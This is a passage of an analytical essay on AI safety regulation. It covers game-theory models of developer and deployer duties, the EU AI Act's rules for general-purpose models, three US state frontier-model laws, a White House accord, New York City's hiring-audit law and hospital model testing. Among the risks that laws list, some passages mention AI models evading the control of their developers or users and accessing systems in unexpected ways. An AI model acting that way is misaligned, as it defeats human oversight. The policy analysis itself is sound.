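The discussion so far has assumed that a rule for one company does not change what the other does. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies what happens when it does. The paper begins with the dilemma that rules for developers alone may exempt companies that use models in risky ways, while rules for downstream companies alone may burden small firms and miss the companies with the most influence over the technology.

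Their game has a regulator, a developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's model to one field, as the vendor does in the screening example. It proceeds in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to split the future revenue.
3. The developer decides how much safety to build in, or drops out.
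4. The specialist decides how much safety to add, or drops out.
5. The companies share the revenue, which rises with the product's final level of safety.

If either company drops out, both earn nothing. Let *b* be the level of safety the developer builds in, *s* the final level and *d* the developer's share of revenue. In the simplest version of the game, the profits are:

Developer: *d* × *s* − *b*²

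Specialist: (1 − *d*) × *s* − (*s* − *b*)²

The squared terms are the costs of safety work, and they mean that each further improvement costs more than the last.

Suppose there is no regulation and the companies split revenue equally. The specialist adds 0.25 to whatever safety level it receives, because any further increase would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The developer also builds in 0.25, for the same reason. The final safety level is 0.50, and each company earns 0.1875.

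Now suppose the regulator requires 0.49 from the specialist and nothing from the developer. The product is already safer than that, but the rule changes what happens when the developer does less. Without the rule, any safety the developer left out would be missing from the final product, and revenue would fall. With the rule, the developer can build in none, and the specialist must supply the whole 0.49 or leave the market. The specialist stays because it still earns about 0.005. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

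Bargaining over the split doesn't prevent this. If the companies choose the split that maximizes their joint profit under the rule, the developer takes about 88 per cent of the revenue and builds in 0.245. The specialist supplies the rest and makes no profit, and the final level is again 0.49. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever each company gets some of the revenue, at least one standard below the unregulated level backfires.

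The fall in safety can be larger than 0.01. With an equal split, the paper's formulas imply that any standard between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe than having no rule, and a standard of 0.38 would lower safety by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by carrying on as before. A standard of 0.50 or above for the specialist alone cannot reduce safety, provided the companies stay in the market, but the developer can still leave so much of the work to the specialist that the specialist earns nothing.

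Setting standards for both companies works better in this model. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the final product must reach 1, each company adds 0.5. Safety doubles, and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. The companies would not achieve this through a voluntary agreement, because each pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue from it. The specialist moves last and would gain by doing less than it had promised. Regulation makes the promise binding, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask to be regulated.

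These results assume that customers pay more for safer products, that both companies know each other's costs and obey the rules, and that nobody pays compensation for harm. They also assume that safety is a single number that the specialist can raise but never lower, although in practice fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. Laufer and colleagues ran nearly 50,000 simulated games in which companies could invest in performance as well as safety, and backfiring again occurred with standards just below the unregulated level of safety. The simulations make the mathematical result more robust, but they are not evidence that real developers behave this way. A regulator seldom knows how safe products would be without its rule, so it may not realise that its standard is weak.

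### A newer model without the backfiring

Tsoy (2026) reaches a different conclusion in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, which models one developer and several downstream firms. The developer invests in safety first and then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms add their own safety work and compete for customers. They bear the losses from accidents, such as fines and damaged reputations, while the developer benefits from safety only because it can charge more for a safer model.

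In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard never lowers total safety investment. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their simplified cost function and their lack of explicit competition and bargaining. Based on the formulas, the cost function appears to explain most of the difference. Laufer and colleagues' specialist adds a fixed amount of safety to whatever it receives, so less safety work upstream makes the product less safe. Tsoy's firms aim for a target level of total safety and make up any shortfall themselves. A standard below their target changes nothing, because they would meet it anyway, and one above the target raises the total without reducing the developer's investment. Neither paper uses data from real companies, so it is still unclear which pattern is more common.

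Tsoy finds that the developer may invest too little in safety. The developer's safety work helps every firm, but each firm negotiates separately and pays for only part of what it gains. Together, the firms would be willing to pay for more of this work. A standard for the developer can correct this, but a standard that is too strict may drive the developer out of the market.

The finding on liability is that if a regulator moves part of the existing liability from the firms to the developer, neither safety investment nor anyone's profit changes, because the developer charges higher fees to cover the cost. The choice of whom to hold liable would then hardly matter. But this result assumes that companies can negotiate over both fees and safety work, understand the risk and can pay. A start-up that accepts a large developer's standard terms is not negotiating, and an employer that doesn't know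 which model its vendor uses cannot price the risk.

Increasing total liability does change behaviour in Tsoy's model, unlike redividing it. It raises safety investment if safety work can prevent most accidents. If many accidents would happen anyway, it can lower investment, because the product becomes less profitable. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, considers only minor errors and not catastrophes, and treats downstream firms as alike in most of the analysis. The last assumption matters here because the 1,000-deployment example depended on differences between deployers.

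### How a rule for one company changes another's prices

Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, leave safety and liability out of their model. They measure consumer surplus, the value that customers get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Their work is still relevant to the placing of duties, because it follows a policy aimed at one part of the chain through to the prices in another. The players are a developer and two competing firms, and the game has four stages:

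1. The developer sets a price for fine-tuning and a price for each use of the model.
2. Each firm decides how much data to use for fine-tuning. More data makes its product better.
3. The firms see each other's quality and set their own prices.
4. Customers choose, and demand for each product depends on its price and quality and on those of its rival.

The developer pays for the computing for fine-tuning, and the firms pay to prepare their data. Both costs grow with the square of the amount of data, at rates Qian and colleagues call *c*<sub>F</sub> for computing and *c*<sub>V</sub> for preparation.

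If a regulator strengthens price competition between the firms, for instance by making them display their full prices, prices fall. But the firms also earn less from a better product, so they have less reason to fine-tune. The developer responds by making fine-tuning cheaper, which offsets some of the loss in quality. Qian and colleagues prove that customers gain overall only if *c*<sub>F</sub> + 2*c*<sub>V</sub> is above a certain threshold. When costs are low, the loss of quality outweighs the lower prices. Subsidies for computing, by contrast, are worth their cost only if the same sum is below another threshold.

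In this model, rules that strengthen competition on quality, such as a ban on exaggerated claims, always help customers. They also raise the developer's profit and lower that of the downstream firms, which spend more on fine-tuning and pay the developer more for it. A regulator that places a duty only on vendors could therefore increase the developer's profit.

In their policy discussion, Qian and colleagues suggest that subsidies suit fields such as health care, where data are expensive to prepare, and that price competition may do harm there. The propositions they prove imply the opposite. The abstract is consistent with the propositions, which are safer to rely on.

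The model also assumes a single developer, so the firms cannot respond to higher charges by switching to a rival. For the screening product, though, a bigger limitation is that consumer surplus leaves out applicants, because the employer is the customer. If a change made the product cheaper and more convenient for recruiters but caused it to reject more people with career gaps, consumer surplus could rise.

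## Duties placed on model developers

Lawmakers who write rules for general-purpose models have mostly begun with the developer, though economic models differ on how much a duty on developers would achieve. The EU's AI Act, laws in three US states and a voluntary agreement with the White House all put duties on the companies that train the most capable models.

### The case for starting upstream

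The argument has four premises:

1. Only a few companies train the most capable models.
2. A flaw in one of these models can reach thousands of products.
3. The developer knows things about the training that nobody downstream can find out.
4. Someone has to catch certain dangers before release, because nobody can undo the harm afterwards.

If all four hold, a regulator can prevent more harm with less effort by supervising a few developers than by inspecting every employer and hospital.

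The easiest premise to support is that there are few developers. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a large general-purpose model takes roughly 100 times as much computing as earlier systems did, which keeps most companies out. But the number depends on who counts as a developer. Many small companies and volunteers publish open-weight models or modified versions of them, and rules covering them all would be expensive to enforce and to obey. If testing, paperwork and an audit cost $5 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 1 per cent of it on compliance, while one with $10 million would spend half. Open developers also cannot recall a model once others have downloaded it. Lawmakers can exempt small or open developers, but an exempt developer might then release a dangerous model.

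The reach of a single flaw is a good reason to act upstream when the behaviour is a flaw in every use, but often it is a flaw only in some. Wang and colleagues point out that the same model can screen tenants, where the main worry is discrimination; write children's stories, where it is unsuitable content; draft legal documents, where it is invented facts; and help programmers, where it is insecure code. A rule for the model can't account for these differences and can address mostly technical properties such as size, so Wang and colleagues call such rules broad in scope but shallow in substance.

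Wang and colleagues say that the law seldom holds makers responsible for uses they could not foresee, and that telephone makers are not liable for crimes people plan by phone. The comparison is limited because a developer that runs its model on its own computers can change it after release and cut off a customer, which a telephone maker cannot do. Wang and colleagues themselves say that upstream companies should not escape responsibility for downstream harm.

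The developer knows more than others about how the model was trained, but this mainly supports a duty to share information. If the law also makes the developer responsible for safety in general, deployers may take less care. In the earlier hospital example, a pharmacist's check let through only 25 of the model's 250 wrong doses. Suppose a new duty leads the developer to halve the errors to 125, and the hospital then drops the check because the model now has a safety certificate. All 125 get through, five times as many as before. The developer would have to remove 90 per cent of the errors to make up for the missing check. In Tsoy's model, downstream firms also do less when the developer does more, but the effect is milder. It is unknown how often real deployers behave this way.

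The need to act before release is the most convincing premise, at least for a few extreme dangers such as biological attacks, where compensation afterwards is little use. Wang and colleagues generally want rules to target uses, but they accept rules for the technology itself on three conditions: rules about uses would be impractical; the danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the rules would do more good than harm.

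One reason to be cautious about placing duties on developers is that companies can avoid technical rules. EU law on genetically modified crops targeted one technique, recombinant DNA, so seed companies turned to radiation and chemicals that cause random mutations, which may be just as risky. Similarly, a developer could find a training method that gives a model the same abilities but keeps it below a legal threshold. Governments can also guard against biological attacks by screening sales of biological materials, whatever the model can do. The case for regulating developers first seems strong for severe dangers that come from a model's abilities, but much weaker for harms that depend on who uses the model and how.

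### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to providers of all general-purpose models. They must:

- keep technical documentation for regulators;
- give companies that build on the model information about its abilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights need only the copyright policy and the summary, unless the model poses *systemic risk*. The Act uses this term for risk that comes from the most advanced abilities, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread at scale along the value chain.

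The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, though it may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance because of its reach, which the Act presumes to be large once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

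Article 55 gives providers of these models four further duties. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that stem from the model's use; report serious incidents; and protect the model against theft and cyberattacks.

Article 55 is short, so independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that explains how to comply with it and with Article 53. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a company decides in advance how much risk it will accept and records this in a framework. For each model, it identifies systemic risks, tests for them, adds safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. By the time of release, it sends a report to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Every signatory must examine four risks: help with chemical,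 biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over the model. It must also look for other systemic risks.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that does not sign must still obey the AI Act and show its compliance in some other way.

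For the first year, the AI Office could not enforce any of this. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model and order changes. In serious cases it can ask a provider to withdraw the model from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and uses its formal powers if the dialogues do not resolve its concerns. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

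A change to the Act in July 2026 also gave the AI Office sole supervision of AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). One regulator can therefore examine both a developer's model and the chatbot the developer builds on it. The screening product would normally still have two regulators, the AI Office for the model and a national authority for the product, because the vendor did not train the model.

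### California, New York and Illinois

The United States has no federal equivalent, but three states have passed similar laws. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act both take effect on 1 January 2027. All three cover *frontier models*, whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU threshold. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

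Illinois generally follows the other two states, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain. A large developer must:

1. publish a framework that says which abilities would make a model capable of catastrophe, and what the company will do about them;
2. publish a report on each new frontier model by the time of release, with a summary of its risk assessments and the part outsiders played in them;
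3. report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone;
4. hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York requires.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
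| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company that brings in $500 million, and it is trivial for the largest developers. New York originally planned fines ten times as high. It cut them when it brought its law closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that the original bill imposed broad duties without enough detail, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

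The Illinois audit is the strictest of the new requirements. An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gave the auditor access to all material it reasonably needed, including text the developer had removed from its public documents. It barred the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and barred the developer from making payment depend on the result. Under the final law, the developer must publish the report within 30 days, with redactions.

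The auditor mainly checks whether the developer did what the law and its own framework require. A developer that sets its danger thresholds too high can still pass by following its framework. The audit is valuable because it makes commitments harder to break, but it does little to ensure that they are adequate.

These laws may not last in their present form. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill in Congress that would override state AI laws for three years. President Trump has also ordered a task force to challenge such laws in court, although AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* found no sign in June 2026 that it had sued any state. Under the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft, large developers would still face audits, carried out by federally licensed organisations they hire (DLA Piper, 2026).

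### The White House accord and the call for binding rules

On 29 September, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with four commitments and no dates. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, note that "super intelligence" here means AI. The accord led to the companies' promises to hire outside auditors in December 2026, and it should bring in auditors a year before Illinois does.

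The companies agreed deadlines with the government on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each must form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, says the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The companies will also "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every December deadline before anyone outside the company had examined a model.

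Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants binding rules. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that he set out five kinds of regulation in an essay on 30 November 2026. They include compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators who work inside the companies, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). He also suggests that the government should be able to block training or releases, and that developers should wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

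David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to suit themselves, often by keeping out competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can afford auditors more easily than a small one. But a rule that benefits a company can also be good for the public, so it's more useful to examine the rule than the motive. A revenue threshold of $500 million exempts most start-ups, and a compulsory wait would slow the leading companies too. The accusation would be much fairer if the plan required a costly licence for everyone who trains a model.

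### Rules without a stated purpose

A vendor can say that its product ranks applications for office jobs, and a regulator can check whether it does so safely. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot state a specific purpose like this. Lawmakers have used three substitutes for a stated purpose, usually in combination.

One is the *capability threshold*. The amount of computing used in training determines which models need attention, and the developer then tests what those models can do. Under a typical framework, a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon would need stronger safeguards before release. The developer doesn't have to predict who will buy access, so the threshold works reasonably well for the extreme dangers discussed earlier.

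Computing power is a crude way to choose which models to regulate, though. Wang and colleagues object that a threshold can miss harmful systems that need little computing, such as bots that spread misinformation, and catch harmless ones that need a lot, such as climate models. The missed systems are the bigger problem, because the EU and Illinois both limit their rules to models that can serve many tasks, which would normally exclude a climate model.

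Another substitute is a broad category of harm. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition applies whether the customer is a hospital or a bank. The earlier version of the bill excluded risks from information publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, which resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's point about pathogens.

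Lawmakers also require companies to consider foreseeable misuse, meaning uses they did not intend but could have predicted. Since 2 December 2026, for example, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems designed to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies to systems and not to models as such. Orrick explains that it also covers systems made for other purposes if such images are "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" without reasonable safeguards. The provider of an ordinary image generator therefore cannot defend itself by saying it sells to advertising agencies.

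These duties don't cover most of what could go wrong with the screening product. If it wrongly rejected 100,000 applicants with career gaps, Illinois would not count that as a catastrophe, because it would involve no deaths or property damage. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act's focus on catastrophe with most other state AI laws and proposals, which concern bias and consumer decisions. AP reports that state lawmakers have retreated from efforts to hold developers accountable for bias, after governors vetoed or otherwise derailed broader bills.

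The EU comes closer, because its definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights. If one model marked down carers at most large employers, its developer might have to treat this as a systemic risk. But discrimination is not among the four risks that the Code of Practice always requires signatories to examine, so whether it is examined depends largely on whether the developer thinks to look. One employer's badly chosen cut-off would not count as a systemic risk. It would fall under the Act's high-risk rules for vendors and employers, which do not apply until December 2027.

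This division makes sense because the vendor and the employer can best see how the product affects applicants. It works less well if the fault lies in the model and they cannot remove it, or can remove it only by losing accuracy, as in Hopkins and colleagues' experiments.

### Whether the duties have changed conduct

There is little evidence yet on whether companies keep such commitments. The best available study, Wang (2025), *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored companies' public conduct against the earlier commitments they made to the Biden administration in 2023. On average, companies earned about half of the available points. The scores rely on what companies disclose, so a company may score low because it did the work without disclosing it. Wang recommends more precise commitments, more public disclosure and more attention to complex supply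 chains. The 2026 accord is more precise than a general promise to behave safely, but a company can still easily satisfy a commitment to "aim to" have a committee meet.

The binding rules are too new to judge. California's law is less than a year old, New York's and Illinois's have not taken effect, and the AI Office has had its powers for four months. If the AI Office's private dialogues lead a developer to add a safeguard, outsiders may never hear of it. Safety frameworks are little evidence that the rules work, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published theirs before any law required it.

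The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a sensible argument for how these laws are designed, but it isn't evidence that they make models safer. Better evidence would be a release that a developer delayed, or a safeguard it added, because of a legal duty. The public parts of the Illinois audit reports may provide some from 2028, since each report must list and explain the developer's departures from the law.

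## Duties placed on deployers

An employer that sets its cut-off too high would break none of the rules for developers, so a regulator can prevent that harm only by regulating the employer. Some laws already regulate deployers, either by covering every hiring or lending decision or by covering AI tools specifically. New York City's hiring law has been in force since July 2023, so there is better evidence on deployer duties than on developer duties, but it is no more encouraging.

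### The case for starting downstream

The Center for Data Innovation (2023) told NTIA that regulators should focus on deployers because their decisions matter most. It supports this with an example of two housing authorities that use AI to distribute financial help. One system aims to minimise the number of evictions. The other gives the family at greatest risk as much help as possible, then moves to the next family until the money runs out. Both systems can work without error and still help very different people. Testing the software would not show which aim is right, so each authority has to choose an aim and defend it.

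Under the Center's proposal, a deployer would need controls to check that its system works as intended and to find and correct harmful results. If the system caused harm, the regulator would set the penalty according to whether the deployer had been negligent or had intended the harm. Nobody upstream would have to predict how customers will use the product. But the regulator could act only after learning of the harm, and rejected applicants, for example, rarely know that a tool scored them badly.

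Existing law also binds deployers. US employment law applies whether a recruiter or a program rejects an applicant. A lender must give its reasons for refusing credit, and a hospital owes patients competent care whatever software its doctors use. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), a study of New York's hiring law, notes that the first US settlement over algorithmic hiring bias came in 2023. iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, paid $365,000 over a system that automatically screened out older applicants.

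Deployers have had little success blaming the software. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* describes how the Dutch tax authority's scoring system flagged thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the cause was a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument on the grounds that an organisation that deploys such a system and acts on its output is responsible for the result.

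In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia also held a company responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that passengers could claim a bereavement discount up to 90 days after buying a ticket. Another page on the airline's website said they could not claim it after travelling. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ruled that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and awarded Moffatt about C$650 plus interest and fees.

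The decision does not bind other courts, but it shows why victims benefit from a downstream rule. Moffatt did not have to find out who had built the chatbot or how it worked. His was also an easy case, since the wrong answer was on the screen and the airline could have checked it against its own policy. A job applicant rejected over a career gap would have a harder case, because they see only a rejection letter.

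### What deployers often lack

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues against rules for deployers alone, because deployers often cannot see risks that arise upstream. A deployer could try to demand information in its contract, but it may not know what to ask for, and a small employer may have to accept the vendor's standard terms. The paper would keep the deployer as the main responsible party but extend regulation to suppliers. Microsoft funded the research, but this conclusion doesn't obviously serve its interests, because Microsoft is one of those suppliers.

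The paper also identifies an incentive for deployers not to monitor their systems closely. Monitoring produces evidence of a deployer's own failures, and a deployer that barely looks can plead ignorance. The evidence can count against the deployer under several laws at once. If a bank's monitoring reveals bias, for example, the bank may have to answer to its financial regulator, its data protection regulator and the authority that enforces the AI Act. The law therefore has to require deployers to look for problems as well as act on the ones they know about.

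Deployers cannot detect some harms, however hard they look. The Center for Data Innovation's own comment gives the example of more than 700 companies, including over 30 per cent of the Fortune 100, that relied on one vendor's tools to screen résumés. The Center cites research by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who found that a tool can be more accurate than human recruiters and still lead to worse hiring overall when several employers share it. An employer is less likely to hire a good candidate whom another overlooked if both use the same ranking.

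The Center uses this finding to warn against hasty rules for individual companies. The finding also weakens the Center's preference for regulating deployers, because an employer cannot correct a problem caused by other employers' purchases.

### Article 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives deployers duties of their own alongside those of providers. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an employer that uses a high-risk system must:

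- follow the provider's instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it;
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose;
- monitor the system and pass relevant information to the provider;
- keep the system's automatic logs, where it controls them, for at least six months;
- tell workers, their representatives and job applicants that it uses the system.

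If the employer has reason to think the system may pose a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider or distributor and the regulator without undue delay, and stop using the system. It must report a serious incident immediately, starting with the provider. Article 27 also requires some deployers, mainly public bodies, to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that most of these duties require deployers to take care rather than to achieve a result. An employer has to appoint a competent overseer, but does not have to guarantee that nobody will be wrongfully rejected. The duty to suspend a risky system is stricter.

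A firm with 40 employees and one personnel manager might receive 600 applications a year through the screening product. The manager can read the instructions, use the product only for the office jobs it covers, inform applicants and keep the logs. The manager can also read a random sample of the applications below the cut-off each month, and lower the cut-off if the sample includes good candidates. These tasks require time and permission to overrule the software, but no technical skill.

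Statistics will help the firm much less. Suppose 30 of the 600 applicants have a career gap, and the product normally passes 20 per cent of applicants. Without a penalty for gaps, about six of the 30 should pass. If the product halves their chances, about three will. But even with no penalty, there is about a 12 per cent chance that three or fewer pass, so the manager could not tell bias from bad luck. A vendor with 40 such customers would have results for 1,200 applicants with gaps. Without a penalty, about 240 of them should pass, and chance could not plausibly explain a result of only 120.

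For a firm this small, the duty to pass information to the vendor may therefore be more useful than its own monitoring, provided the vendor asks all its customers for the same figures. If the vendor's terms allow it, the firm could also compare scores for paired résumés, as the vendor might. That could reveal the penalty, but not whether the model or the vendor's instructions caused it. Article 26 does not mention such a test, and the firm would have to repeat it whenever the vendor changed models, and it might not know when that happened.

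### New York City's hiring law

Europe's deployer duties for recruitment do not apply yet, but New York City already imposes narrower ones. Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary on their websites, and notify candidates.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and racial or ethnic groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives women an *impact ratio* of 0.8. US regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule.

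Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and does not require employers to act on a bad audit result, as JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains. Ordinary discrimination law still applies to employers. The audit also does not cover age or disability, so a penalty for career gaps would show up only if it affected one sex or racial group more than another.

Another weakness of the audit is that, for tools that give scores, it compares the share of each group scoring above the median, wherever the employer sets its cut-off. It can therefore miss the effect of the cut-off, the one decision that is entirely the employer's. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and they are 14 men and six women, the ratio for interviews is 0.43.

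To see whether employers complied, Wright and colleagues recruited 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, as job seekers might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted audits. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent other employers. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

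The law's definition of a covered tool probably explains much of the low count. A tool counts only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion, and the city's rules define this by how the employer uses the result:

| How the employer uses the score | Does the law apply? |
|---|---|
| It relies on the score alone | Yes |
| It gives the score more weight than any other factor | Yes |
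| It lets the score overrule a recruiter's conclusion | Yes |
| It gives the score the same weight as experience and references | No |

Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that companies essentially decide for themselves whether the law covers them. An employer can say that its recruiters consider the score among other things, and an outsider cannot check how much they rely on it. Of the 26 employers that replied to Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

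The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have used one in a way the law doesn't cover. Others may have hidden an audit or never commissioned one. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public can count the employers that comply but cannot tell which of the rest are breaking the law.

Employers also have a reason to keep bad results private. The highest fine for a single continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. Auditors interviewed for a companion study by Lara Groves and colleagues said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. These auditors believed many tools on the market have impact ratios below 0.8, yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected were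 that low. The published audits may therefore make hiring software look fairer than it is.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, with broadly similar results. By November 2024, they had found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. Many applicants do not state their sex or race. The researchers show that, depending on how those applicants fared, tools that appear to satisfy the four-fifths rule could often be breaking it.

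Enforcement was weak too. The city's consumer and worker protection department relied on complaints, but applicants seldom know enough to complain. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent of those calls never reached the department. The department found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department agreed to most of the recommended changes, including interviews with companies and demonstrations of their tools.

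The law's definition would need to change even if enforcement improved. Wright and colleagues suggest applying the law to any tool that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. That would burden some employers that barely look at the scores, but a regulator could tell whether the law applies by examining the product alone. They also recommend a central public collection of audits, which would spare researchers the hundreds of hours that Gerchick's team spent searching for them.

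The city placed the duty on employers partly because it has no authority over vendors based elsewhere. But auditors hired by employers usually lack direct access to the vendor's software and training data. Some employers posted their vendor's report, so the 18 audits included only 13 different ones. A shared audit is cheaper, but it combines results from many employers and may be a poor guide to any one employer's results.

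The law led at least one company to stop using these tools for jobs in New York. Whether that reduced discrimination is unknown, because the law does not require a comparable audit of human recruiters.

### Hospitals

Hospitals have more expertise and better records than most employers, so local testing should be easier for them. Paige Nong and colleagues (2025), writing in *Health Affairs*, studied survey answers from 2023. According to Healthcare Dive, they found that 65 per cent of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61 per cent had tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44 per cent had tested them for bias.

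These figures can make hospitals look more careless than they are. ONC, the federal office for health information technology, separates hospitals that tested most or all of their models from those that tested only some:

| Hospitals using predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested at least some models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested most or all models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested at least some models for bias | 73% | 74% |
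| Tested most or all models for bias | 44% | 57% |

Nong's lower figures appear to count only the hospitals that tested most or all of their models. Testing has become more thorough, but in 2024 more than two-fifths of these hospitals did not report testing most of their models for bias. The hospitals reported on their own practices, about half of those surveyed did not respond, and the percentages don't measure the quality of the tests.

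The differences between hospitals are more worrying than the average rate of testing. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test locally than those that used models from their records vendor. Yet a hospital that buys a model knows less about it and has more to learn from a local test, as the sepsis model's uneven results showed. Richer hospitals and members of larger health systems also tested more. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, Nong and colleagues suggest that others may skip tests because of cost, because they lack technical skill or financial incentive, or because they believe nobody requires them.

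Responsibility can also be unclear inside a single deployer. In ONC's 2024 figures, 74 per cent of hospitals said several groups were accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. The groups could provide useful independent checks, or each could assume that another has done the evaluation.

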